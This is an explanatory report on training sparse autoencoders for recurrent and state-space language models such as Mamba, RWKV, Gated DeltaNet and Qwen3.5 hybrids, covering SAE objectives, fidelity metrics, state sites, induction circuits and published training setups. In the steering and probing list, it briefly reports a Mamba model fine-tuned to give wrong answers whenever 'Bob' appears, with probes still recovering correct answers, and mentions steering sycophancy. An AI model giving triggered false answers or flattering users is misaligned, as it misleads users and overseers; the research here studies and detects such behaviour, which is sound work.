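# Sparse autoencoders on state-space and recurrent language models

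## What is a sparse autoencoder, and how do recurrent language models differ from transformers?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), also called a dictionary, is a small neural network that represents the internal activity of a larger one as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers train SAEs on language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The numbers inside a language model are hard to interpret directly, but a single feature often corresponds to something a person can name, such as a part of speech or a topic.

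Nearly all published SAEs were trained on activations from transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. Recurrent language models, such as Mamba and RWKV, carry a fixed-size memory from token to token, whereas a transformer keeps a record of every earlier token. Training an SAE requires only activation vectors, so the method can also be used on recurrent models. But these models hold part of their information in the fixed-size memory, which transformers lack and which is a matrix in newer designs.

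### Superposition

At each token position, a language model computes vectors of numbers called activations. Single neurons respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity, so labelling each number with one concept is usually not enough to interpret the model. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) gives polysemanticity as a reason to work with SAE features instead of neurons.

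The usual explanation is superposition. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions but far more that are nearly perpendicular, and a model can give each concept one of these as long as few concepts occur together. For example, three features can be represented in two dimensions by unit vectors 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is active, with strength 1, projecting the activation onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the feature strengths exactly. When two are active at that strength, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the same method finds the right features but at half strength. When all three are active, the vectors cancel and the features can't be recovered. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse. SAE training also relies on sparsity, since it searches for a large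 set of directions from which a few are enough to rebuild each activation.

### Encoder, decoder and the two ways of enforcing sparsity

Let $x$ be an activation vector of width $d$, and let the SAE have $n$ hidden units, with $n$ larger than $d$. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}.$$

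The encoder, on the left, turns the activation into $n$ numbers $z$; ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and the $b$ terms are learned offsets. The decoder, on the right, builds the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that hidden unit $i$ adds to the reconstruction, scaled by $z_i$. A feature is a hidden unit together with its direction.

Training minimises

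$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss. Because the network has more hidden units than input dimensions, it could make this loss small while using most of its units at once. The second term, $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of $z$, discourages this by penalising activity. This L1 method has two drawbacks. Researchers have to tune $\lambda$ by trial because it controls the number of active features only indirectly, and the penalty pulls every active value towards zero, so features fire more weakly than an accurate reconstruction needs.

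TopK removes the penalty and fixes the number of active features instead:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 .$$

A TopK encoder keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. In Gao and colleagues' comparisons, TopK had lower reconstruction error than the ReLU version at the same sparsity, and the difference grew with dictionary size.

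### How researchers score a dictionary

L0 is the average number of features active at one token. In a TopK dictionary it is $k$. Reconstruction error means little without L0, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches $d$. Even a low error at a low L0 does not guarantee that the features are meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature could reconstruct every activation perfectly and have no useful structure.

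Fidelity, meaning how well the reconstruction preserves the activation and the model's predictions, has two common measures. Variance explained compares the reconstruction error with the error of always guessing the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{variance explained} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert_2^2}.$$

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than the mean. The score weights directions by how much they vary, though, and a direction that varies little may still matter a great deal for the next word. Researchers therefore also run the language model with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ and record its loss, the usual measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Loss recovered puts the result on a scale:

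$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{reconstruction}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{clean}}},$$

where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss of the untouched model and $L_{\text{zero}}$ the loss with the activation set to zero.

This scale makes reconstructions look better than they are. If a model has a clean loss of 3.0 and a loss of 10.0 when the activation is set to zero, a reconstruction that raises the loss to 3.35 scores 95%, although an increase of 0.35 is large for a language model. Gao and colleagues report that their dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 recovers 98.2% of the loss, but that GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicts text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. The denominator also depends on where in the model the activation is. Zeroing the output of one layer usually raises the loss less than zeroing everything the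 model has computed so far, so percentages from two different places are not directly comparable.

Dead features never, or almost never, activate. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead after 10 million tokens without activity. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of features died in their experiments, which wastes computation and worsens the reconstruction. They reduced the problem by starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding an auxiliary loss that trains dead features to model the remaining error. With both remedies, 7% of the features in the dictionary of 16 million features were dead.

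### The residual stream

Transformers and the recurrent models treated here share one structure, the residual stream. At every token position the model carries a vector of constant width, and each layer reads that vector and adds its own output to it. For position $i$ and layer $l$,

$$r_i^{(l)} = r_i^{(l-1)} + f^{(l)}\big(r_1^{(l-1)},\dots,r_i^{(l-1)}\big),$$

where $f^{(l)}$ is whatever the layer computes from the current and earlier positions. Since layers only add, the vector at any depth is the running sum of the token's initial embedding and everything earlier layers have contributed. An SAE for a transformer's residual stream fits Mamba's without any change of form, though the stream is only one of several sites where researchers can train a dictionary.

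Depth is harder to compare. Wang and colleagues work with Pythia-160M, a transformer with 12 blocks, and Mamba-130M, which has 24. Both have residual vectors of 768 numbers. A transformer block contains an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. A Mamba block does both jobs at once but is half the size, so *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023), which introduced the architecture, stacks two of them for every transformer block to match its parameter count.

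### A growing cache against a fixed-size state

In an attention layer, every token produces a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the current query with the keys of all tokens so far and returns an average of their values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. While generating text, the model must store all the keys and values in the KV cache, which gains an entry with every token. As Gu and Dao put it, attention does not compress its context at all.

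A recurrent layer instead keeps a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers. Each token modifies the state, and the layer computes its output from the updated state. The work per new token therefore stays constant, whereas in attention it grows with the length of the text. However, the layer loses exact access to earlier tokens. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested recall in small two-layer models that had to retrieve 256 key-value pairs from a sequence of 2,048 tokens. A model with a state of 8,192 numbers recalled 72.93% of the pairs, and doubling the state size raised this to 94.97%.

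Each entry in a KV cache belongs to one token position, while a recurrent state stores what it retains from all earlier tokens in the same numbers. This makes a considerable difference when interpreting the memory. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) infers from superposition theory that features sharing a recurrent state should overlap there, much as they do in an activation vector.

### Inside one Mamba block

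Mamba is a state-space model (SSM), a type of recurrent network that updates a hidden state with a rule that is linear in its input. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024), the paper that introduced Mamba-2, describes the original Mamba block step by step.

The block takes a normalised copy $u_t$ of the residual vector and applies two input projections, $x_t = W_x u_t$ and $z_t = W_z u_t$. Each result is twice as wide as the residual stream, so Mamba-130M has 1,536 channels per branch. The $x$ branch then passes through the memory, and the $z$ branch later acts as a gate.

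The block then applies a short convolution, which mixes the current value of $x$ with its values at the last few tokens, separately for each channel. The block applies SiLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, to the result to get $c_t$. The convolution lets information move between neighbouring tokens before it reaches the recurrent state.

The selective state update follows. Each channel $j$ owns a small state vector $h_{t,j}$ of $N$ numbers:

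$$h_{t,j} = \exp(\Delta_{t,j}A_j)\odot h_{t-1,j} + \bar{B}_{t,j}\,c_{t,j}, \qquad y_{t,j} = C_t^{\top}h_{t,j}.$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $A_j$ holds learned negative numbers, so the exponential lies between 0 and 1 and acts as a decay. $\bar{B}_{t,j}$ determines how the input enters the state and $C_t$ how the layer reads it out. The step size $\Delta_{t,j}$ sets the balance. When it is large, the old state fades and the current input takes over; when it is close to zero, the state passes on nearly untouched and the input leaves hardly a trace. Gu and Dao show that in the simplest case, with one number per channel, the rule reduces to

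$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1}+g_t\,x_t,$$

with a gate $g_t$ between 0 and 1 that depends on the input.

"Selective" refers to this dependence on the input. Mamba computes $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from $c_t$, whereas earlier state-space models used the same update at every token. Gu and Dao tested the effect of this change on a task in which a model must copy certain tokens, scattered at random distances, and ignore the filler between them. The Mamba block reached 56.4% accuracy with the fixed update and 99.8% with the selective one.

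The block then multiplies $y_t$ entry by entry by the gate $\mathrm{SiLU}(z_t)$, which can shut off channels at this position. Finally, the output projection $W_o$ maps the result back to the width of the residual stream, and the block adds it to the stream.

### Matrix states: Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and RWKV-7

More recent recurrent layers divide their channels into heads, each with a matrix as its state. Papers differ in their symbols and matrix orientations, but the following notation covers all of these layers. Let $S_t$ be the state of one head after token $t$, and let all vectors be columns. The layer computes a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$ from the token, and the head's output is $o_t = S_t q_t$ before normalisation and gating.

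The simplest update, linear attention, is $S_t = S_{t-1}+v_tk_t^{\top}$. The term $v_tk_t^{\top}$ is an outer product, a rank-1 matrix whose columns are all multiples of $v_t$. Multiplying it by a query $q_t$ gives $v_t(k_t^{\top}q_t)$, the stored value scaled by the match between key and query. This update never removes anything from the state, and once there are more keys than dimensions, the stored values start to interfere with each other. The three architectures below differ mainly in how they remove old information from the state.

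| Architecture | State update | Write |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | $S_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1}+v_tk_t^{\top}$ | $v_tk_t^{\top}$ |
| Gated DeltaNet | $S_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1}(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^{\top})+\beta_tv_tk_t^{\top}$ | $\beta_tv_tk_t^{\top}$ |
| RWKV-7 | $S_t=S_{t-1}\big(\mathrm{diag}(w_t)-\hat{\kappa}_t(a_t\odot\hat{\kappa}_t)^{\top}\big)+v_t\tilde{k}_t^{\top}$ | $v_t\tilde{k}_t^{\top}$ |

The last column shows the write, which is what one token adds to the state. The write is an outer product in all three, and the rank-1 atoms of state dictionaries depend on this.

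In Mamba-2, a single number $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1 shrinks the whole state at each token. Dao and Gu write $x$, $B$ and $C$ for what this report calls the value, key and query, and the formula absorbs the step size into them. They usually set each side of the state matrix to 64 or 128, so each head's state holds 4,096 to 16,384 numbers. Unlike Mamba's block, the Mamba-2 block computes $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ directly from its input rather than from the convolved branch, and it normalises the gated result before the output projection.

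Uniform decay cannot remove one stored item and spare the rest. Gated DeltaNet, which Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) introduced in *Gated Delta Networks*, adds a targeted eraser, the delta rule. Take $\alpha_t=1$ and a key of length 1, and write $v_{\text{old}}=S_{t-1}k_t$ for the value stored under that key. After the update, the same key returns

$$S_tk_t=(1-\beta_t)\,v_{\text{old}}+\beta_tv_t,$$

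so $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the old value that the new one replaces. Keys perpendicular to $k_t$ still return what they did before. Mamba-2 would return $\alpha_tv_{\text{old}}+v_t$, a mixture of old and new. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, models of 1.3 billion parameters had to retrieve a number hidden in 4,000 tokens of essay text. Gated DeltaNet scored 92.2%, Mamba-2 56.2%, and DeltaNet, which has the delta rule but no decay, 18.6%.

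RWKV-7, one of a family of openly released recurrent models, loosens the delta rule further. Its decay $w_t$ and replacement strength $a_t$ are both vectors. The decay lets each key channel fade at its own rate, keeping at least about 55% of its content per token. The layer also erases along one key, $\hat{\kappa}_t$ (normalised to length 1), but adds along another, $\tilde{k}_t$. Apart from decay, a token can therefore change the state by a matrix of rank 2, even though the write alone has rank 1. Peng and colleagues use a state of 64 by 64 numbers per head.

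Young's paper on state dictionaries differs from these definitions in two ways. It gives the Gated DeltaNet rule in an equivalent transposed form, with $k_tv_t^{\top}$ as the write. It also describes Mamba-2 as updating a diagonal state, but in Dao and Gu's formulation the state is a full matrix and only the decay is diagonal, being a scalar times the identity matrix.

The older RWKV-4 has no matrix state. As Peng and colleagues summarise it, the layer keeps two running vectors,

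$$s_t=e^{-w}\odot s_{t-1}+e^{k_t}\odot v_t,\qquad s'_t=e^{-w}\odot s'_{t-1}+e^{k_t},$$

the first a decaying sum of weighted values and the second the matching sum of weights, so that their ratio is a weighted average of past values. The decay $w$ is a learned constant that does not respond to the input. Without an outer product there are no separate key and value sides to the write, and methods that depend on a matrix-shaped write do not apply to this model.

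### Hybrid models

A hybrid model mixes recurrent layers with attention layers, because a few attention layers can look up details that a fixed-size state has lost. Yang and colleagues built one by combining Gated DeltaNet layers with sliding-window attention, which covers only a set number of recent tokens (about 2,000 here), so its cache stops growing. On six retrieval tasks, the hybrid averaged 39.0%, compared with 37.0% for a transformer trained on the same data and 30.6% for Gated DeltaNet without attention. However, the inputs were cut to about the width of the window, so the attention layers could reach nearly the whole text, and the result is weak evidence about recall over longer distances.

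Young trains most of the state dictionaries on Qwen3.5, a family of hybrid models that combine attention layers with recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers. In a hybrid, both kinds of layer add to the same residual stream, but only the recurrent layers have a state, so a dictionary trained on that state leaves out whatever the model retrieves through attention.

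## Where in a recurrent model can a dictionary be trained?

An SAE can be trained on any set of vectors, and a recurrent model produces several kinds. Researchers can record the residual stream between layers, the input to the state update (in Mamba, the vector $c_t$ that leaves the convolution and SiLU), the output that the layer adds to the stream, the whole recurrent state, or a single token's write to that state. The table compares these sites for Mamba-130M.

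| Site | Size | What a feature there would describe | What an edit there changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 768 | Anything the model has computed so far at this token | All later layers, and through their states, later tokens |
| Input to the state update | 1,536 per layer | What the layer takes in from the last four tokens | This token's write, the decay of the old state and the readout |
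| Layer output | 768 per layer | What one layer contributes at this token | Later layers, but not the layer's own state |
| Whole state | 24,576 per layer | Something the layer retains from the text so far | The layer's output at this token and later ones, until the change fades |
| Single write | 24,576 per layer | What one token adds to the memory | One contribution to the memory |

### State size and dictionary size

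Each of the 1,536 channels in a Mamba-130M layer has a state vector of 16 numbers (Hossain, Logan and colleagues, 2025, *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*). One layer's state therefore holds 24,576 numbers, 32 times the width of the residual stream, and the 24 layers together hold 589,824.

Dictionaries for vectors of this length need many weights. The residual-stream SAEs of Wang and colleagues have 32 features for every input number, which makes 24,576 features and about 19 million decoder weights. At the same ratio, an SAE on a single layer's state would have 786,432 features and 19.3 billion decoder weights, while the language model itself has 130 million parameters.

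In Gated DeltaNet, a head with a 128-by-128 state holds 16,384 numbers. The smallest Qwen3.5 model that Young studies has 16 such heads per layer, or 262,144 numbers per layer, so Young trains a separate dictionary for each head. Each write to a head's state is also a 128-by-128 matrix, but it is fully specified by a key and a value, which are vectors of 128 numbers each. A dictionary atom built from two such vectors needs 1/64 as many parameters as an unrestricted one.

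Mamba's writes are compressible for another reason: each depends only on $c_t$, so 1,536 numbers determine all 24,576 entries.

### Inside the layer: state input and layer output

$c_t$ also determines the decay and the readout $C_t$, so a dictionary trained on it covers everything a token can do to Mamba's state. But an edit to $c_t$ changes the write, the decay and the readout together. Removing one stored item without changing the decay requires editing the write itself.

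The layer output omits any information in the state that the layer does not read out at the current token. A feature learned from the output therefore describes what the layer uses from its state at that token, which can be much less than the state contains.

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses activations from this part of Mamba-130M. The paper calls them hidden states, but they have 768 entries, the width of the layer output, while the recurrent state has 24,576. The team ranked these entries by how much they vary across texts, kept those whose removal hurt next-token prediction, and multiplied them by 5 or 2 while the model was running. The method improved performance by an average of 8.27% across seven state-space models and six benchmarks.

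This shows that edits at the site can change behaviour. It's weak evidence about individual features, though, because the procedure selected 668 of the 768 entries in Mamba-130M and so amplified nearly the whole vector. The paper's autoencoder also differs from the SAEs described so far. It compresses 768 numbers to 230, which the paper describes as a low-rank projection, and has no large set of features to choose from.

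### The case for the residual stream

The residual stream is the same kind of object in every architecture treated here. Wang and colleagues needed a kind of object common to both models to compare Mamba with Pythia, because Mamba has hardly any counterpart to the neurons in a transformer's MLP. Mamba also has no direct equivalent of attention heads.

Existing methods also work on it with little or no change. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three of them on Mamba and RWKV models:

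- **Steering vectors.** These are the difference between a model's average activation on answers that show some behaviour and on answers that do not. Adding a multiple of this vector to the residual stream makes the behaviour more or less likely. In Mamba 2.8B the largest change in probability was 0.15, compared with 0.2 in BTLM-3B, a transformer pretrained on the same dataset. Some behaviours, such as sycophancy, hardly moved in either model.
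- **The tuned lens.** This method trains a small linear map for each layer that turns the residual vector into a prediction of the next token. The predictions improved steadily with depth in Mamba and RWKV-4, as they do in transformers.
- **Linear probes.** The team fine-tuned Mamba to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes trained on prompts without "Bob" could still extract the correct answer from the residual stream when the model's output was wrong.

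None of these experiments uses an SAE, but each relies on meaningful directions in the residual stream, and SAEs rely on them too.

Residual-stream features are less useful for studying memory. As Young points out, a residual-stream feature is a vector and cannot take the place of a matrix-shaped write. Nor is there a simple way to translate one into the other. Suppose that two features are active at a token and contribute keys $k_1$ and $k_2$ and values $v_1$ and $v_2$. Even if every step before the write were linear, the layer would write

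$$(v_1+v_2)(k_1+k_2)^{\top}=v_1k_1^{\top}+v_2k_2^{\top}+v_1k_2^{\top}+v_2k_1^{\top}.$$

The last two terms each depend on both features, so a list of the features active at a token doesn't directly show what the token stores.

### The case for the state

A recurrent layer passes information from one token to later ones only through its state, apart from a short buffer for the convolution. A dictionary trained on the state could identify what the layer has stored, including information it has not yet used in any output.

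Edits to the state also persist. Suppose that someone adds a small matrix $\delta S_t$ to the state of a Gated DeltaNet head and the text continues unchanged. The layer computes its later keys, values and gates from the residual stream below it, which the edit has not touched, so the later writes are the same with and without the edit. They cancel when one run is subtracted from the other. Following Young, but in the matrix orientation used earlier, the difference between the two runs evolves as

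$$\delta S_{t+1}=\alpha_{t+1}\,\delta S_t\big(I-\beta_{t+1}k_{t+1}k_{t+1}^{\top}\big).$$

The edit fades with the decay $\alpha$, and later keys can overwrite parts of it. At each token, the edit changes the head's output by $\delta S_tq_t$ before normalisation and gating, so it has no direct effect until a query matches it.

Paulo and colleagues found that steering also works through the state. They computed a steering vector from Mamba's and RWKV-5's states in the same way as from the residual stream, and it shifted the models' answers. Steering both was slightly more effective than steering either alone, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. They suggest that steering the residual stream already alters the state.

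They also added a state vector just once, at the last token before RWKV-5's response to "Tell me a story about dogs", whereas residual-stream steering usually adds its vector at every generated token. A vector built from the prompts "Use French." and "Write in English." produced a story in French. The paper shows a handful of sample stories and gives no success rate.

The same persistence makes the state awkward to train on, since each state is the decayed previous state plus one write. If the decay is a constant $\alpha$ and the writes are all equally large and mutually perpendicular, the cosine similarity of two states $n$ tokens apart approaches $\alpha^n$ in a long text. With $\alpha=0.95$, the similarity is 0.95 for neighbouring states and still 0.60 for states ten tokens apart. The newest write accounts for only about 10% of the state's squared length. Real writes are not perpendicular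 and real decays vary, but consecutive states overlap heavily whenever decay is slow.

Consecutive states overlap, so a thousand of them are far less varied than a thousand independent examples. A feature may also stay active long after the token that caused it, which makes it harder to label from the text where it fires. Young adds that a dictionary with unrestricted atoms can rebuild the state well and still merge several writes into one atom. Training on single writes avoids the overlap. WriteSAE is a compromise that trains on states but restricts its atoms to the shape of a write.

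### Induction and the off-by-one pattern

Wang and colleagues traced where Mamba-130M stores the information it uses in an induction task. In this task, token A is followed by token B, and when A appears again later, a model that has learned the pattern predicts B. Transformers typically do this with two attention heads. One copies information about A to the position of B, and the other, at the second A, finds that position and retrieves B.

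The team used path patching to locate the equivalent steps in Mamba. They ran the model on the original sequence and on a corrupted version with a different token in place of B. They inserted one activation from the corrupted run into the original run, let its influence spread only along chosen paths, and measured the change in B's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. They used 128 random sequences for each distance between the two A's. The table gives the average change. For the last column, they replaced A instead of B in the corrupted sequence.

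| Distance between the A's | Layer-17 state | Layer-20 state | Layer-17 state input, token after B | Before convolution, at B | Before convolution, at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −9.65 | −2.02 | −9.69 | −9.11 | −8.27 |
| 16 | −8.09 | −1.81 | −11.25 | −15.17 | −9.44 |
| 32 | −8.73 | −1.48 | −16.84 | −13.95 | −11.35 |
| 64 | −10.16 | −0.99 | −10.64 | −13.71 | −9.07 |
| 128 | −8.44 | −0.66 | −9.13 | −9.50 | −8.96 |

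For the first two columns of results, the researchers replaced the state just before the second A, one layer at a time. Layer 17 mattered most at every distance. A drop of 8 in B's logit divides the odds of B against a token with an unchanged logit by about 3,000. Most other layers had little effect, although layer 12 lowered the logit by about 2 at the two longest distances, more than layer 20 did there.

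Next, the team looked for the token at which the information enters layer 17's state. Replacing the state input $c_t$ at A or at B had almost no effect, but replacing it one token after B cut the logit by 9 to 17. Before the convolution, the information is at A and B themselves. The convolution covers the current token and the three before it, so at the token after B it can combine the information from A and B and pass it to the state.

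Wang and colleagues call this delay the off-by-one pattern. The architecture doesn't require it, since the convolution window at B already contains both A and B. In preliminary work on a second task, the model had to complete sentences such as "Then, Brandon and Mark went to the hospital. Mark gave a computer to" with "Brandon", and information about each name again entered the state at the token immediately after it. They don't know why the pattern forms. The evidence comes from two tasks on one small model, so the pattern may not hold for larger models or other recurrent designs.

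The layer and the token position both matter for dictionaries. A state dictionary for layer 5 would probably miss the stored pair altogether. A dictionary trained on layer 17's state input could have a feature that fires on a comma because of the name before it. A researcher who labelled features by the tokens they fire on would call it a punctuation feature. The experiment doesn't show that such a feature exists, because each patch replaced a whole activation rather than a single direction within it.

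### What an autoencoder can recover from Mamba's state

Hossain and colleagues studied what Mamba's state contains as a whole. In their setup, a frozen Mamba model reads a text, and its final recurrent state becomes the starting state of a second Mamba model, which they train to reproduce the text. The second model also receives the convolution state, a buffer of 1,536 by 4 numbers per layer. Together, the two models form an autoencoder that is not sparse and has no dictionary of features. They trained separate autoencoders for text lengths from 4 to 256 tokens and for Mamba models from 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

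They scored the reconstructions with ROUGE F1, which measures overlap with the original text on a scale up to 100. Mamba-130M scored 98.6 on texts of 4 tokens, 85.0 on 128 tokens and 66.6 on 256 tokens. The 4-token score is weak evidence about the recurrent state, because the convolution buffer alone spans the whole text. Larger models generally did better on long texts.

The reconstructions were much less accurate for some material than for the rest. On news text in chunks of 256 tokens, those from Mamba-130M omitted 50.8% of numbers, the highest rate for any part of speech, and 35.8% of tokens in the names of organisations, the highest for any type of name. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the rates were 22.7% and 12.3%. With Mamba-130M, mathematical text of the same length scored 41.6, compared with 69.7 for web text. Tweets in African American Vernacular English scored 59.7, while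 versions of the same tweets in Standard American English scored 65.3. Sequences of random numbers were almost entirely lost, scoring 0.5.

Hossain and colleagues link these losses to rarity in the training data. In a sample of Mamba's training text, each distinct number appeared 14 times on average, whereas each distinct determiner, such as "the", appeared about 16,000 times. Determiners also had the lowest omission rate. The researchers could not run the same check for dialect because they had no tool for tagging it.

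The paper's evidence on position is inconsistent. According to the text, tokens early in a sequence are lost up to six times as often as those at the end, but according to a figure caption, later positions have more errors.

A successful reconstruction is better evidence than a failed one. If the second model reproduces a rare name, the information was very likely in the state. If it fails, the state may have lost the name, or the second model may not have learned to extract it. The paper acknowledges this problem and argues that its method is sound because it reproduces known effects of text length and model size. But the same effect of length could appear if the second model struggled with long texts. At 64 and 256 tokens, the 790-million-parameter model also scored higher than the larger one, which suggests that the second model's training affects the scores.

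The second model is also a language model, so it can often guess a missing "the" from the surrounding text, but it can't guess a missing number this way. Guessing may therefore explain part of the difference between determiners and numbers. A dictionary trained on the state would not have this problem, because it has to reconstruct the state's values rather than produce plausible words.

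## How are dictionaries trained on the residual streams of Mamba, RWKV and hybrid models?

Researchers train an SAE on a recurrent model's residual stream the same way they do on a transformer's. They run the frozen model over a large amount of text, record the residual vector at each token after a chosen block, and fit the SAE to those vectors. Published training setups differ in the layers they cover, the size of the dictionaries and the method of enforcing sparsity, and most descriptions omit settings needed to reproduce the work.

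### Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M

Wang and colleagues trained one SAE after every block of Mamba-130M (24 SAEs) and Pythia-160M (12 SAEs). Each has 24,576 features and uses the standard design, with ReLU and an L1 penalty. The encoder and decoder of each SAE together have about 38 million weights, so the 24 Mamba SAEs have about 900 million, seven times as many as the model itself.

Both language models were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They also share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so the same document produces vectors at the same token positions in both models.

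The team cut every document to 1,024 tokens and placed a start token before it. The models processed this token, but the team excluded its activation and that of the end-of-text token from the SAE's training data. Activations from the same document are highly correlated, so a batch of consecutive tokens contains little variety. To mix documents, the team collected activations in a buffer and shuffled it each time they refilled it.

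The starting weights already make the SAE a fairly accurate autoencoder. The team gave the decoder columns random directions and a common length $c=\sqrt{2d/n}$, which is 0.25 for $d=768$ and $n=24{,}576$. They set the encoder to the transpose of the decoder and all biases to zero. If $u_i$ is the unit vector along column $i$, the untrained SAE computes

$$\hat{x}=c^2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{ReLU}(u_i^{\top}x)\,u_i .$$

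For a random direction $u$, the average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(u^{\top}x)\,u$ is $x/(2d)$. The sum over $n$ features is therefore about $c^2nx/(2d)$, which equals $x$ at this column length. The expected squared error is $2d/n$ times the squared length of $x$, or about 6% of it, and the team describes the starting loss as near zero. Each vector activates about half of the features, some 12,000, so training mainly has to make this reconstruction sparse.

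The team trained all SAEs with Adam, a common form of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.0008. An early study of transformers, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), also used Adam, at a similar rate of 0.001. It trained on 5 to 50 million activation vectors from the Pile, and one run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

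The October 2024 version of Wang and colleagues' paper doesn't report the penalty weight $\lambda$, the number of training tokens or the resulting L0. There is no obviously correct value for $\lambda$. When Cunningham and colleagues varied it, sparsity and accuracy traded off smoothly, with no bend in the curve to suggest a value. Another team could therefore follow the same steps and get much sparser or denser dictionaries.

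### Other dictionaries for small recurrent models

Wang and colleagues repeated nearly the same experiments on RWKV-4-169M, which uses the older RWKV design without a matrix state. They list no separate training settings for it. The RWKV features matched Pythia's slightly less well than Mamba's did, and they name SAE training as one possible cause.

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, trained their own dictionary for Mamba-130M because they found no robust public one for its middle layers. It has 12,288 features, half as many as each of Wang and colleagues' dictionaries, and also uses an L1 penalty. It covers only layer 12, which is the thirteenth of 24 blocks if layers are counted from zero, as is usual in such software.

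For the transformer in their comparison, Nagaraj and colleagues downloaded an existing SAE for Pythia-70M, which has 32,768 features and covers the residual stream after the fourth of six blocks. The Mamba SAE is at 54% of its model's depth and the Pythia SAE at 67%, though the paper describes both as the midpoint. The Mamba dictionary has 16 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, and the Pythia dictionary has 64 times as many. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller dictionary may merge concepts for lack of room, which would look like a property of Mamba. They don't report the learning rate, number of training tokens, L0 or reconstruction error for the Mamba dictionary, so readers can't judge how serious this problem is.

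Sunku Mohan and colleagues trained their compressing autoencoder for Mamba-130M on WikiText-2, a small set of Wikipedia articles. They then applied dictionary learning, an older family of methods for sparse decomposition, to the 230 numbers it produces and obtained 512 directions. These directions can describe only the information that the compression preserves. The team used the autoencoder and the directions to characterise Mamba's activity, for example how strongly it reflects a token's position in the text. They did not use them to choose steering targets, so the gains from steering are not evidence that the dictionary found useful features.

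### Qwen3.5 and Qwen-Scope

Much larger dictionaries exist for Qwen3.5, the family of hybrid models that Young used for state dictionaries. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) describes one member, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, whose 40 layers form ten groups of four, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. It is also a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer contains 256 small feed-forward networks, called experts. Each token passes through eight of them plus one that all tokens share, so only about 3 billion of the 35 billion parameters are active at each token.

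The Qwen team trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream after every layer of four Qwen3.5 models. The release, described in *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also includes TopK SAEs for three transformers from the earlier Qwen3 series.

| Model | Layers | Residual width | Features per dictionary | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 24 | 2,048 | 32,768 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 4,096 | 65,536 | 50 or 100 |
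| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 5,120 | 81,920 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, narrow | 40 | 2,048 | 32,768 | 50 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, wide | 40 | 2,048 | 131,072 | 100 |

The release contains 320 dictionaries for Qwen3.5, two per layer. In the first three models, the two dictionaries for a layer differ only in L0, so researchers can study the effect of sparsity alone. For the 35B model, the wider dictionary also has the higher L0, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of width from that of sparsity. The 27B dictionaries were trained on the instruction-tuned model, and the others on base models, which have had only pretraining.

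The Qwen team added the auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues, with a weight of 1/32, to limit dead features. They report that almost all the dictionaries had a negligible number of dead features, but they don't give counts.

They also removed activations with extremely large norms (vector lengths) from the training data. With a squared-error loss, if one vector is 100 times as long as the others, the same relative error on it adds 10,000 times as much to the loss. These outliers appeared most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, both transformers, and especially at the first token of a sequence, so the filter seems to have mattered less for the hybrids. The dictionaries may reconstruct these outliers badly because they were not trained on them.

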